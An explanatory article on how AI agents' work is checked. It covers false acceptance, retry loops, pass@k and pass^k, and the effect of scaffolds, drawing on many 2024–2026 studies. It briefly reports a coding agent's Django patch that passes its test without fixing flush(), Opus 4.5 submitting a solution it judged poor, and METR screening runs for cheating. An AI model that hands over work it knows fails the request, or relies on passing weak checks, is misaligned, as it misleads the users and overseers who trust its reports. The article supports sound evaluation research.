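# What AI agents can do and what can be confirmed that they did

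## Capability, reliability and confirmed work

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions to complete a task. Agents edit code, run programs, fill in web forms and hand parts of a job to other agents. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as pursuing goals "with little to no human oversight". People usually check an agent's work using something such as a test suite, a human reviewer, a proof checker or another model. These checks are sometimes wrong, and agents succeed in some runs and fail in others. An agent can therefore be capable of a kind of task even when nobody can show that a particular run did what the user asked. This limits how much work people can safely leave to an agent without review.

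### A fix that passed its tests

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once had a small bug in the wrapper around the output stream that its commands use to send text. Calling the wrapper's flush() method should have pushed out any text still waiting, but it did nothing. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) gave this bug, Django issue 13516, to agents running on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and Devstral. The Qwen agent edited the code, the tests passed, and the agent reported the bug fixed.

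A user who reads the agent's message and the test log at this point knows that:

- the agent reported a fix;
- the test for this bug failed on the old code and passes on the new code;
- the other selected tests pass as well.

The user does not know:

- whether calling flush() now does anything;
- whether the edit broke something that no test covers;
- whether the test would have failed on a wrong fix;
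- whether the agent would succeed if it got the same bug again.

In this case flush() still did nothing. The agent had instead changed write() so that every write also flushed the stream. The test writes some text, calls flush(), writes again, and then checks only whether a flush reached the stream at any time. The writes had caused one, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the call to flush() and checked for a new one from that call alone, the patch failed. The patch also introduced a crash by raising an error for output objects that can write but cannot flush, which had worked before.

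The Devstral agent fixed the bug correctly, but the original test gave the same results for its patch as for the faulty one. This is one bug and one faulty patch from a small model, so it gives no estimate of how often this happens, but it does show that a patch can be wrong even when the test log is accurate.

### The terms

The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, retries and sub-agents. A *check* is any procedure that accepts or rejects an agent's output. *Capability* is what an agent can achieve in at least some runs under favourable conditions. *Reliability* is how often an agent succeeds when given a task once, under the conditions of use. *Confirmed work* is work that someone other than the agent has shown to meet the request, using a check that would probably have rejected the work if it didn't. *Safe autonomy* is the range of work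 an agent may do without review while the risk stays below a stated limit.

Capability, reliability and confirmed work can each change while the others stay the same. Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks once. Agent A has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, while Agent B always succeeds at 50 of them and always fails at the rest. Both complete about 50 tasks, so they are equally reliable over the set, but A is capable of all 100 and B of only 50. If a developer then raises A's chance on every task to 90%, A becomes more reliable but, in this sense, no more capable. Benchmarks capture part of the difference with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed.

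The amount of confirmed work can change without any change to the agent or its code. The Devstral patch was correct, but the original test alone did not confirm this, because it also passed a patch that left flush() useless. A test that clears the earlier record just before the call to flush(), then checks for a flush before anything else is written, rejects the bad patch and passes the Devstral patch, confirming it on this point.

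How much autonomy is safe for an agent depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts drafting an email, which is easy to undo, with sending one. An agent that gets one message in twenty wrong may be acceptable for drafting. Letting it send messages raises the risk, even though its capability and reliability stay the same.

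*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more widely, to cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety (a limit on how bad failures are). Its consistency score for a task on which an agent succeeds with probability p is (2p − 1)². Agent B scores a perfect 1 because its results never vary, and agent A scores 0. The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Stronger models have appeared since, so the size of that lag may have changed, but developers still need to measure capability and reliability separately.

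### The two errors of a check

A check can accept an output that does not meet the request, which is a *false acceptance*, or reject one that does, which is a *false rejection*. Researchers in automatic program repair have long used a separate word for code that has only passed its tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a patch is "plausible" when it passes a given test suite, and correct only when the program behaves as intended across its whole range of use. Any finite test suite samples only part of that range.

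Coding agents now write many of their own tests, and recent measurements show that these tests accept some wrong code and reject some correct code. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 agent configurations write tests for 619 programming tasks, then ran those tests on 82,579 patches from coding agents. The tests from GPT-5.6-sol were the best at catching wrong patches, rejecting 88.57% of them on average, but they accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Each benchmark's official tests determined which patches counted as correct, and those tests also make errors.

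Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance outside pure coding in *VerifierBench*, where 19 models wrote checks for 222 agent tasks, including tool use and customer service. Depending on the model, the checks accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's check rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that the task allowed. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution. Such a check never accepts invalid work, but it can't confirm valid work either, so a low false acceptance rate isn't enough to recommend a check without knowing how much valid work it accepts.

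### What share of accepted outputs is right

Someone holding an output that has passed a check wants to know how likely it is to be right. Three quantities settle this. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, a the chance that the check accepts a right output, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

share of accepted outputs that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

The share of passing attempts that are right is the fraction of all attempts that are right and pass, divided by the fraction of all attempts that pass, whether right or wrong. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, and machine-learning researchers call it precision.

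Suppose an agent is right one time in five (p = 0.2), and a check accepts every right output (a = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 are right and all of them pass. Of the 800 wrong attempts, 40 pass. The check accepts 240 outputs in total, of which 200 (83%) are right. The other 40, or one in six, are wrong, even though the check rejects 95% of wrong outputs.

*Odds Law* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to derive the same result in terms of odds. Passing a check multiplies the odds that an output is right by a/f. Here the check multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 20, giving 5 to 1. The starting odds matter as much as the check. If the same agent moves to harder tasks, where it is right one time in fifty, only 29% of the outputs that pass the same check are right. This helps to explain the finding in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor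 and Narayanan, 2024) that programs from weaker models were more often wrong even after passing the standard tests.

f is hard to estimate because it depends on which wrong outputs the check is given. An agent that misreads a request may then write a test that repeats the misreading. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore treats the rate of false acceptance as varying from one error to the next, and recommends measuring it on the agent's own errors. A check that catches nearly all artificial bugs may do much worse on the bugs a particular agent tends to produce.

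Passing tests is still strong evidence that a patch is correct when the original program was almost right and the tests were designed to catch wrong answers. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 patches that had passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and found only 4 wrong, or 1.85%. The paper calls this a false-positive rate, but it is a share of accepted outputs, so it corresponds to one minus the formula above, not to f. The paper suggests that the figure is low because debugging starts from a program that is almost right. The tests also came from programming contests, whose organisers design them to catch wrong answers.

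### Evaluation, control and deployment

A benchmark score counts accepted outputs, right or wrong. In the worked example, the agent would score 24% although it was right 20% of the time. If the check accepted no wrong outputs and only half of the right ones, the same agent would score 10%. Scores can therefore be too high or too low, and sometimes the cause is the software around the tests. Yin and colleagues had planned to use 37 tasks from a benchmark named Terminal-Bench but discarded all of them, 35 because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Even when a score is accurate, benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evaluation gap".

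Control concerns which actions may go ahead without a person's approval. It matters when a check can run, what it examines and whether anyone can reverse the action. A check that runs after a payment has left the account, for example, comes too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the requirements for safe delegation. The agent must interpret the request correctly, the person asking must have the authority to ask, each action must be permissible under current conditions, the environment must carry it out as assumed, and someone must observe the final state and its important side effects. If something fails, containment or recovery must follow. Even a fluent explanation from the agent does not verify that any of these requirements was met. On a website, for instance, the visible page can look right even though the agent has changed the wrong account.

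Companies seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviewed 92 studies of agents in software development and concluded that adoption depends mainly on whether someone can verify the output. Only 13 of the studies came from industrial settings, but in those, companies consistently limited agents to bounded actions with checkable results. In one system for deciding on automotive software releases, a planning agent works out a strategy and a second agent may take only actions on a fixed list.

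After an agent is deployed, someone will eventually find the errors its checks missed, and it matters who finds them and when. In the worked example, 40 of the 240 accepted outputs are wrong, and nothing distinguishes them from the correct ones. The faulty Django patch would have crashed immediately for users whose output objects cannot flush, but users who called flush() and saw their text arrive late might have taken months to suspect a bug that the project's records listed as fixed.

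### The comparison with human work

A strong objection is that demanding confirmation of everything an agent does would hold it to a standard that no workplace meets, since human work also goes into use without full confirmation. Colleagues skim each other's code, managers sign reports they have half read, and most of the time this works. Human judgement is also an imperfect check. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five independent judgements on each. All five agreed on only 118 patches, or 62.4%. They also cite evidence that novice programmers, like machines, write patches that pass the available tests but fail others.

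The objection is correct about full confirmation, but it leaves out how much else supports the trust people place in each other's unchecked work.

Accountability is one such support. Tomašev and colleagues point out that delegating a task also assigns responsibility and authority, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. A programmer who ships a bad fix has to explain it and may lose standing, and so has a reason to check the fix carefully first. An agent faces none of these consequences, which fall on the person who accepted its work. That person therefore needs another reason to accept it.

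Engineers and agents also differ in their track records. An employer who lets an engineer release code unreviewed has usually watched that engineer for years and knows which kinds of job go wrong. An agent's record is for a particular model in a particular scaffold, and both change often. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues list the rapid obsolescence of the underlying models as a barrier to adoption. A company can build up a record for an agent, but after each update it has to find out how much of that record still applies.

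The volume of output is probably the hardest difference to overcome. Organisation theorists call the number of workers one manager can effectively oversee the "span of control", and Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to people supervising agents. If one accepted change in six is wrong, a programmer who makes six changes a week leaves one error for colleagues to find, while a group of agents that makes 6,000 leaves 1,000. Agents may also repeat the same error. The Qwen agent produced the same faulty Django patch in both of its runs, under different conditions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the capacity to do work is growing faster than the capacity to verify it, and that each company still has a private incentive to deploy unverified work. Checking that is sufficient for a team of ten people can therefore be insufficient for agents, even if the agents make no more mistakes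 per task.

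## Retrying until a check passes

Running an agent again is much cheaper than building a better one, so many systems repeat a task until a check accepts the result. This raises the share of tasks that end with an accepted output, but it doesn't always raise the amount of confirmed work by as much. When the check is imperfect and the tasks vary in difficulty, outputs accepted on later attempts usually deserve less trust than those accepted on earlier ones.

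### Eight trials of the same request

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that puts an agent between a customer and a company's database. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. The agent gets a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing records. The retail part has 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline part has 50 tasks.

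In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to hear both amounts. The agent should make only one change to the database, the return of the water bottle, and tell the customer the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The researchers wrote each script so that the policy and the customer's wishes left only one correct final state, which the agent may reach by any steps. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with that state and searches the agent's messages for the required information.

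This check is fast and requires little subjective judgment, but Yao and colleagues point out that passing it may not be enough. An agent that returns the bottle without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but still leaves the database in the right state.

In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o, the best of 12 models, succeeded on 61.2% of retail tasks in a single trial. Its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight trials of the same task, averaged over the tasks, was below 25%. If every task had carried the same 61.2% chance, that figure would have been about 2% (0.612 to the eighth power). The tasks must therefore have differed widely, with some that GPT-4o got right nearly every time and others that it rarely did. Because of this variation, eight trials of one task are an easier test than eight different tasks, since an agent with GPT-4o's average would get eight randomly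 chosen tasks from this set all right only about 2% of the time.

### Two estimates from one set of runs

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Researchers estimate pass@k and pass^k for that task from the same two numbers:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and it is zero when there are fewer than k runs to choose from. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

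Suppose an agent succeeds in six of ten runs, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. Four of these contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 97%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. The plain success rate is 60%, and a developer could truthfully quote any of the three figures. Putting the observed 60% into 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k would give 94% and 22%, but these estimates are biased when there are few runs. Counting subsets gives the right value on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains this for pass@k.

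Yao and colleagues credit pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code, where unit tests can show which programs in a batch work. Yao's group proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where nobody can choose the best of several attempts. The underlying model could exceed either estimate after more training.

### Scores of current agents

Single-trial scores have risen considerably since 2024. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent models on the current English version of τ-bench, which has revised tasks and an added telecom part where the agent talks a customer through repairing a phone connection. With corrected scoring, the best averages were 88.9% on retail and 98.5% on telecom, both from Qwen3.5-397B, and 87.3% on airline, from GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2. A newer banking part is harder. The top score listed by Artificial Analysis,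 a company that benchmarks AI models, is 51.3%, from Qwen3.8 Max.

The scoring needed correction because τ-bench's software contained a retry loop. When an agent sent an empty reply or a malformed tool call, the software treated this as an infrastructure error, tried again up to three times, and left the run out of the average if the error persisted. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with empty replies and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures, it scored 28.7%. The correction made little difference to strong models. Yano and colleagues also found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks had no solution or no single right answer, which lowers the score that even a perfect agent can get. According to Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline set have known faults in their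 grading or wording.

Newer benchmarks with repeated trials still show large gaps between succeeding once and succeeding many times. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts each at 507 business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. Programs checked the company's records for wrong, missing or extra changes. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 57.4% of single attempts. It completed 93.9% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and had a pass^20 of 47.5%. Its lead is nine points on single attempts but 30 on pass^20, because it fails mostly on particular tasks, while Kimi-K3 fails occasionally on a great many. Both pass^20 figures are somewhat high because Li, Ko and colleagues raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth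 power. A task with 19 successes in 20 therefore contributes 0.36, whereas the formula above gives zero.

The gap between passing at least once and passing every time is smaller when there are fewer attempts. In *E-Bench* (2026), where agents must make exact changes inside software products, Kimi-K3 passed at least one of three attempts on 87.6% of tasks (pass@3) and all three on 58.8% (pass^3).

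Retries can also change which agent looks better. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code the agent had left after the previous one. An attempt succeeds if the final code passes every hidden test. GPT-6 Astra completed 53.2% of chains in one attempt and GLM-5.3-Flash completed 51.1%. With eight attempts at each chain, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 77.5% at least once and GPT-6 Astra completed 63.9%. A user who could identify a successful attempt among eight would therefore prefer GLM-5.3-Flash, although the two agents are nearly equal on a single attempt.

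### A retry loop on one task

Identifying the good attempt requires a check. On a benchmark, the grader does this using hidden tests or a target database. Outside the benchmark, a retry loop has only the check its owner was able to build, and it stops at the first output that passes.

As in the previous section, p is the chance that an attempt is right, and a and f are the chances that the check accepts a right and a wrong output. Take a single task and assume that the attempts are independent. The check accepts any one attempt with probability s = pa + (1 − p)f, and the loop continues if it rejects, so

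chance of an acceptance within N attempts = 1 − (1 − s)^N

For any s above zero, this approaches 1 as N grows. The share of accepted outputs that are right stays at pa/s whichever attempt the check accepts, because a fresh attempt doesn't depend on how many came before it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, multiplies the two to obtain the chance that the loop hands over a right output:

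(pa / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

More attempts raise this chance toward a limit of pa/s. With the previous section's figures (p = 0.2, a = 1 and f = 0.05), the limit is 83%. One attempt delivers a right output 20% of the time, and a loop of up to ten attempts delivers one 78% of the time. The chance of delivering a wrong output rises in the same proportion, from 4% to 16%.

### Easy and hard tasks together

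Real workloads mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 tasks. Each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a right output on half of them and a 1% chance on the other half. The check still accepts every right output and 5% of wrong ones.

| Attempts allowed | Accepted | Right | Wrong | Share of accepted that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 105 | 45 | 70% |
| 3 | 365 | 248 | 117 | 68% |
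| 10 | 697 | 428 | 269 | 61% |
| 30 | 920 | 487 | 433 | 53% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 501 | 499 | 50% |

Going from one attempt to ten raises acceptances from 15% to 70% of tasks, and multiplies the number of right accepted outputs by four and wrong ones by six. The agent and the check stay the same, but the mix of remaining tasks changes. By the tenth attempt, the loop has already accepted outputs for most of the easy tasks, leaving about 42 easy tasks and 288 hard ones. Accepted outputs are right 83% of the time on easy tasks but only 17% on hard ones, so an output that passes on the tenth attempt is right just 42% of the time.

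The share falls here because the tasks that stay open longest are also those where an accepted output is least likely to be right. It can rise instead if the tests vary more in quality than the tasks do in difficulty. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of success per attempt on every task, half the tasks have a perfect test, and the other half have a test that accepts half of all wrong outputs. After one attempt, only 50% of accepted outputs are right, because the weak tests have accepted many wrong ones. Most of the tasks closed by further attempts are those with perfect tests, so the share climbs towards 67%.

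The best limit on attempts depends on how much a wrong output costs. In the table's example, the best limit is seven if a wrong output costs as much as a right one earns, and two if it costs twice as much. If it costs four times as much, the owner is better off not running the agent, even if computing is free.

### The experiments of 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt real software issues from GitHub up to 250 times each. The share it solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per issue with this cheaper model solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

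In these figures, each project's own tests are used both to choose the patch and to grade it, so a wrong patch that passes counts as a success. Brown and colleagues also studied maths problems, where no test could identify the right answer. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. When they chose a final answer by majority vote or with a model that scores answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

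Stroebl and colleagues ran the retry loop on HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, using one set of tests to accept programs and a more thorough set to grade the accepted ones. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and gradually for the Code Llama models. They traced this to a split in difficulty like the one in the table, in which easy tasks were solved within a few attempts and hard ones tended to produce faulty programs that passed the first set of tests. When they set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

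Stroebl and colleagues also concluded that if a strong model's first attempts are right more often than a cheap, weaker model's *accepted* outputs, the weaker model cannot catch up, however many times it retries. They said this weakened the case for resampling made in earlier work, including the 2024 paper *AI Agents That Matter*, which used unit tests to check answers to coding tasks. Kapoor co-wrote both papers.

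### Tests on newer models

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) have since directly tested the prediction that late acceptances deserve less trust. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, they sorted maths problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted a solution, and human experts re-examined a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% false where the model had needed two attempts, 35% where it had needed three or four, and 49% where it had needed five to eight. Two language models that judged accepted solutions also found more errors as the attempts increased, but they judged only 13% and 24% false in the five-to-eight group. An owner who audited the loop with either model would have missed at least half the errors in that group. The main experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the rates may be quite different for the strongest current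 models. Still, logging how many attempts each output took requires little effort, and a reviewer can use the log to decide what to read first.

The spread of difficulty behind this effect persists in stronger agents. Cuadron and Gupta ran ten of them on 280 chains. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed on 16% of the chains and all ten succeeded on another 16%. If failures were independent, the expected number of such chains would be less than one. Iyengar uses an older model to show how much this spread reduces the benefit of retrying. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves maths problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce a right answer to 96% of them, but the actual figure is 61%.

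#### Checks that add little

Retrying until a check passes helps little if right and wrong outputs pass at nearly the same rate, which can happen when agents write their own tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents extended a program in stages, and 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of those, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new feature, compared with 50.4% of all stages. A pass therefore multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.1, so retrying until tests like these pass would produce an output scarcely more likely to be right than a first attempt. Having agents review finished code doesn't solve the problem either. When Cuadron and Gupta asked agents whether an implementation was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time.

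*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how much accuracy falls when errors are added to a perfect check. A model with about a billion parameters answered 512 school maths questions 32 times each. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, and using a perfect check to pick from the 32 answers raised this to 77.2%. Reversing 10% of the check's verdicts at random lowered accuracy to 53.1%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 28.7%, below the 45.5% from a majority vote with no check. A check that looked only at the answer's format scored 21.3%, about the same as picking at random.

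A retry loop never starts if the first attempt passes the check, even when the code is wrong. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed all the visible tests failed hidden ones. In one experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash could have revised its code in 55 cases but never did, because every program passed the visible tests on the first attempt. Five of those programs failed the hidden tests, and allowing more retries would not have fixed them.

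The value of f also changes when the owner switches to another model. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong HumanEval programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of the wrong ones from GPT-4o. Weak models' accepted programs are still wrong more often, because weak models write many more wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and every right program passes. Then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 97% of the strong model's. An owner who upgrades the model and keeps the old estimate of f will expect too few errors.

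#### More judges, or a better choice

One remedy is to ask several AI judges and take the majority verdict. Iyengar compared a single judge call with the majority of nine calls, using eight different judges. On a set of maths problems, the extra calls changed final success by at most 0.3 points, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls added 4.8 points with 64 attempts per question. The benefit of more judges therefore depends on how much their mistakes overlap, which an owner can measure on a small sample with known answers.

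*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) found that generating more candidate answers can improve accuracy, which is evidence against a general pessimism about retries. The experiment used Gemini 1.5 Pro, held the number of verification attempts constant, and included only questions with both right and wrong candidates. The researchers had expected accuracy to fall because the model had more wrong answers to rule out. But a larger pool is also more likely to contain a right answer with a clear argument behind it, and their method can pick out that answer because it compares the candidates, whereas a retry loop takes the first one that passes.

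Choosing the best candidate also has limits. In Iyengar's data, submitting the answer rated highest by a combination of judges and scoring models reached 86% to 93% on the maths problems, well above choosing by the judges' verdicts alone. On GPQA, the same method reached about 43%, less than a single call to one judge did.

### When retries deserve their good scores

None of these problems arises when the check accepts no wrong outputs (f = 0), because every accepted output is then right, however many attempts it took. If the check also accepts every right output, the loop's success rate is exactly pass@N.

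Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, comes close to this ideal because a simple program can follow a plan and see whether it works. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), a model's first plan solved 59.5% of 598 puzzles, and a checker choosing from five plans solved 99.0%. If the puzzles were all equally hard and the attempts independent, five attempts would have solved 98.9%, so hardly any puzzles were consistently beyond the model. A committee of AI judges also reached 99.0% with the same five plans, but used 113.7 million tokens. Generating the plans for the checker took 18.1 million, and stopping at the first valid plan would have taken 6.1 million. In mathematics, proof checkers can test a model's proofs in a similar way.

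In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (January 2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on agents, argued that such cases are uncommon. He gives the example of a 20-sided die that has to land on 20. It succeeds 5% of the time, yet its pass@100 is 99.4%, because almost anything looks good when k is large enough. People who use agents see one success in ten attempts as a broken product, and in a job with several steps they need every step to work. Brooker makes an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop, where each extra attempt adds the same cost while the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially.

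A pass@k score describes how a system performs in use if the check that selects the successful attempt on the benchmark is also available there. The Blocksworld checker is available because it needs only the rules of the puzzle. The hidden tests of a coding benchmark usually are not, since a developer who asks for a new feature seldom has a finished set of tests for it. The target database of τ-bench is never available, because a company that already knew what a customer's order should look like after the call could make the change without an agent.

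Limited outside feedback can still help. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed it one repair before the next request. On average, this raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their errors with this message, and between a quarter and a half when it also named the failing test. But the repairs also increased the share of chains in which the agent broke a passing test, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

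Retrying also requires that failed attempts have no lasting effects. A developer can delete a bad program, but if an agent refunds the wrong customer, the refund has already gone out by the time a check rejects the run. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) therefore counts recovery on a later attempt as a success only for non-destructive tasks. If the agent leaks a password on its first call, the run is a failure whatever the agent does next. In customer service, retrying also depends on the customer's patience. Yao and colleagues left out agent designs that learn from their own failed attempts, reasoning that a real agent has one chance to serve the user.

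Where attempts are harmless and the check is imperfect, improving the check usually helps an owner more than raising the limit on attempts. In the example with 1,000 tasks, a limit of ten attempts per task and a check that accepts 5% of wrong outputs, the loop delivered 428 right outputs and 269 wrong ones. If the check accepts only 0.5% of wrong outputs and nothing else changes, the loop delivers 487 right outputs and 32 wrong ones. With the weaker check, the owner would have to raise the limit to 30 attempts per task to get as many right outputs, and would also get 433 wrong ones.

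## One model under different scaffolds and budgets

Besides running a retry loop, a scaffold determines which tools the model has, how much of its earlier work it can see and how long it may run. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six jobs: presenting the environment to the model, managing its context, running the control loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and verifying and governing the work. Developers can change any of these without retraining the model, which may raise its benchmark scores. Whether people can also leave the model to do more work unattended depends on what caused the increase.

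### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR has made most of its estimates with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe adds sub-agents. Before every step, one suggests a strategy, several propose actions and others rate the proposals, and the agent takes only the highest-rated action. Programmers mostly use other scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the companies have optimised for their own models. Sceptics have therefore suspected that METR's figures understate what agents can do in real use.

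Nikola Jurkovic of METR tested this in February 2026, in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Jurkovic measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with the same budgets as before, 8 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Where a new scaffold did much worse than the old one, Jurkovic checked the transcripts for technical faults and restored credit for right answers that the scoring code had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks. The runs were also checked for cheating, with an automatic scanner and a manual review.

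Using its own scaffolds, METR (2026) had estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes (confidence interval 170 to 729) and that of GPT-5 at 214 minutes (117 to 480). METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that March, so its later figures differ. To compare scaffolds, Jurkovic recomputed the horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

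This is stronger evidence against a large advantage than against a moderate one. Jurkovic thought that extra prompting against giving up early might moderately improve both specialised scaffolds. He also thought that the related model GPT-5-Codex might do better in Codex, though probably not by more than a factor of two. At the pace METR estimates for models released since 2023, a factor of two corresponds to a little over four months of progress. A shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain the result, because quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary estimate.

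The transcripts suggest that the lack of a user is another explanation. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the fourth step of its plan, but submitted it anyway. A person watching would probably have sent it back. METR's reply to the sceptics is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks run with no human input. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff use a small development set to choose a scaffold for each model, and the candidates include both products.

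The sceptics may still be right that a skilled programmer with Claude Code gets more done than METR's figures imply. But the programmer does part of the checking, so the extra output isn't evidence about unattended work. A study of Claude Code use, quoted on the website Ftrain, found that only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. According to the study, that figure shouldn't be compared directly with Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours. The horizon is measured in human working time, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

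### Benchmarks where the scaffold mattered more

METR's result does not hold on every benchmark. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks that involve reproducing scientific results from published code. Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) compiled scores for the same Claude models in Claude Code and in CORE-Agent, a general scaffold from Princeton University. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.8% in CORE-Agent and 62.2% in Claude Code, a difference of 11 tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 35.6 points higher in Claude Code, a difference of 16 tasks. The baseline may explain some of the contrast with METR's result. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each specialised scaffold with the general one that suited its model.

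Other comparisons found modest differences in success but very large ones in token use or cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times. In Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval*, Kimi K3 passed between 50.0% and 66.7% of trials across 12 configurations. Each configuration had 30 trials, so the best and worst were only five successes apart, but the median cost per task ranged from $1.05 to $18.34.

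### The same models with larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, instead kept the scaffold fixed and changed the budget. Its paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested six models, from Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. All used a ReAct-style loop. When the context grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the model replaced earlier material with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if it kept repeating itself. The model was told whether its answer was right in half of the runs, and only that the answer had been saved in the other half.

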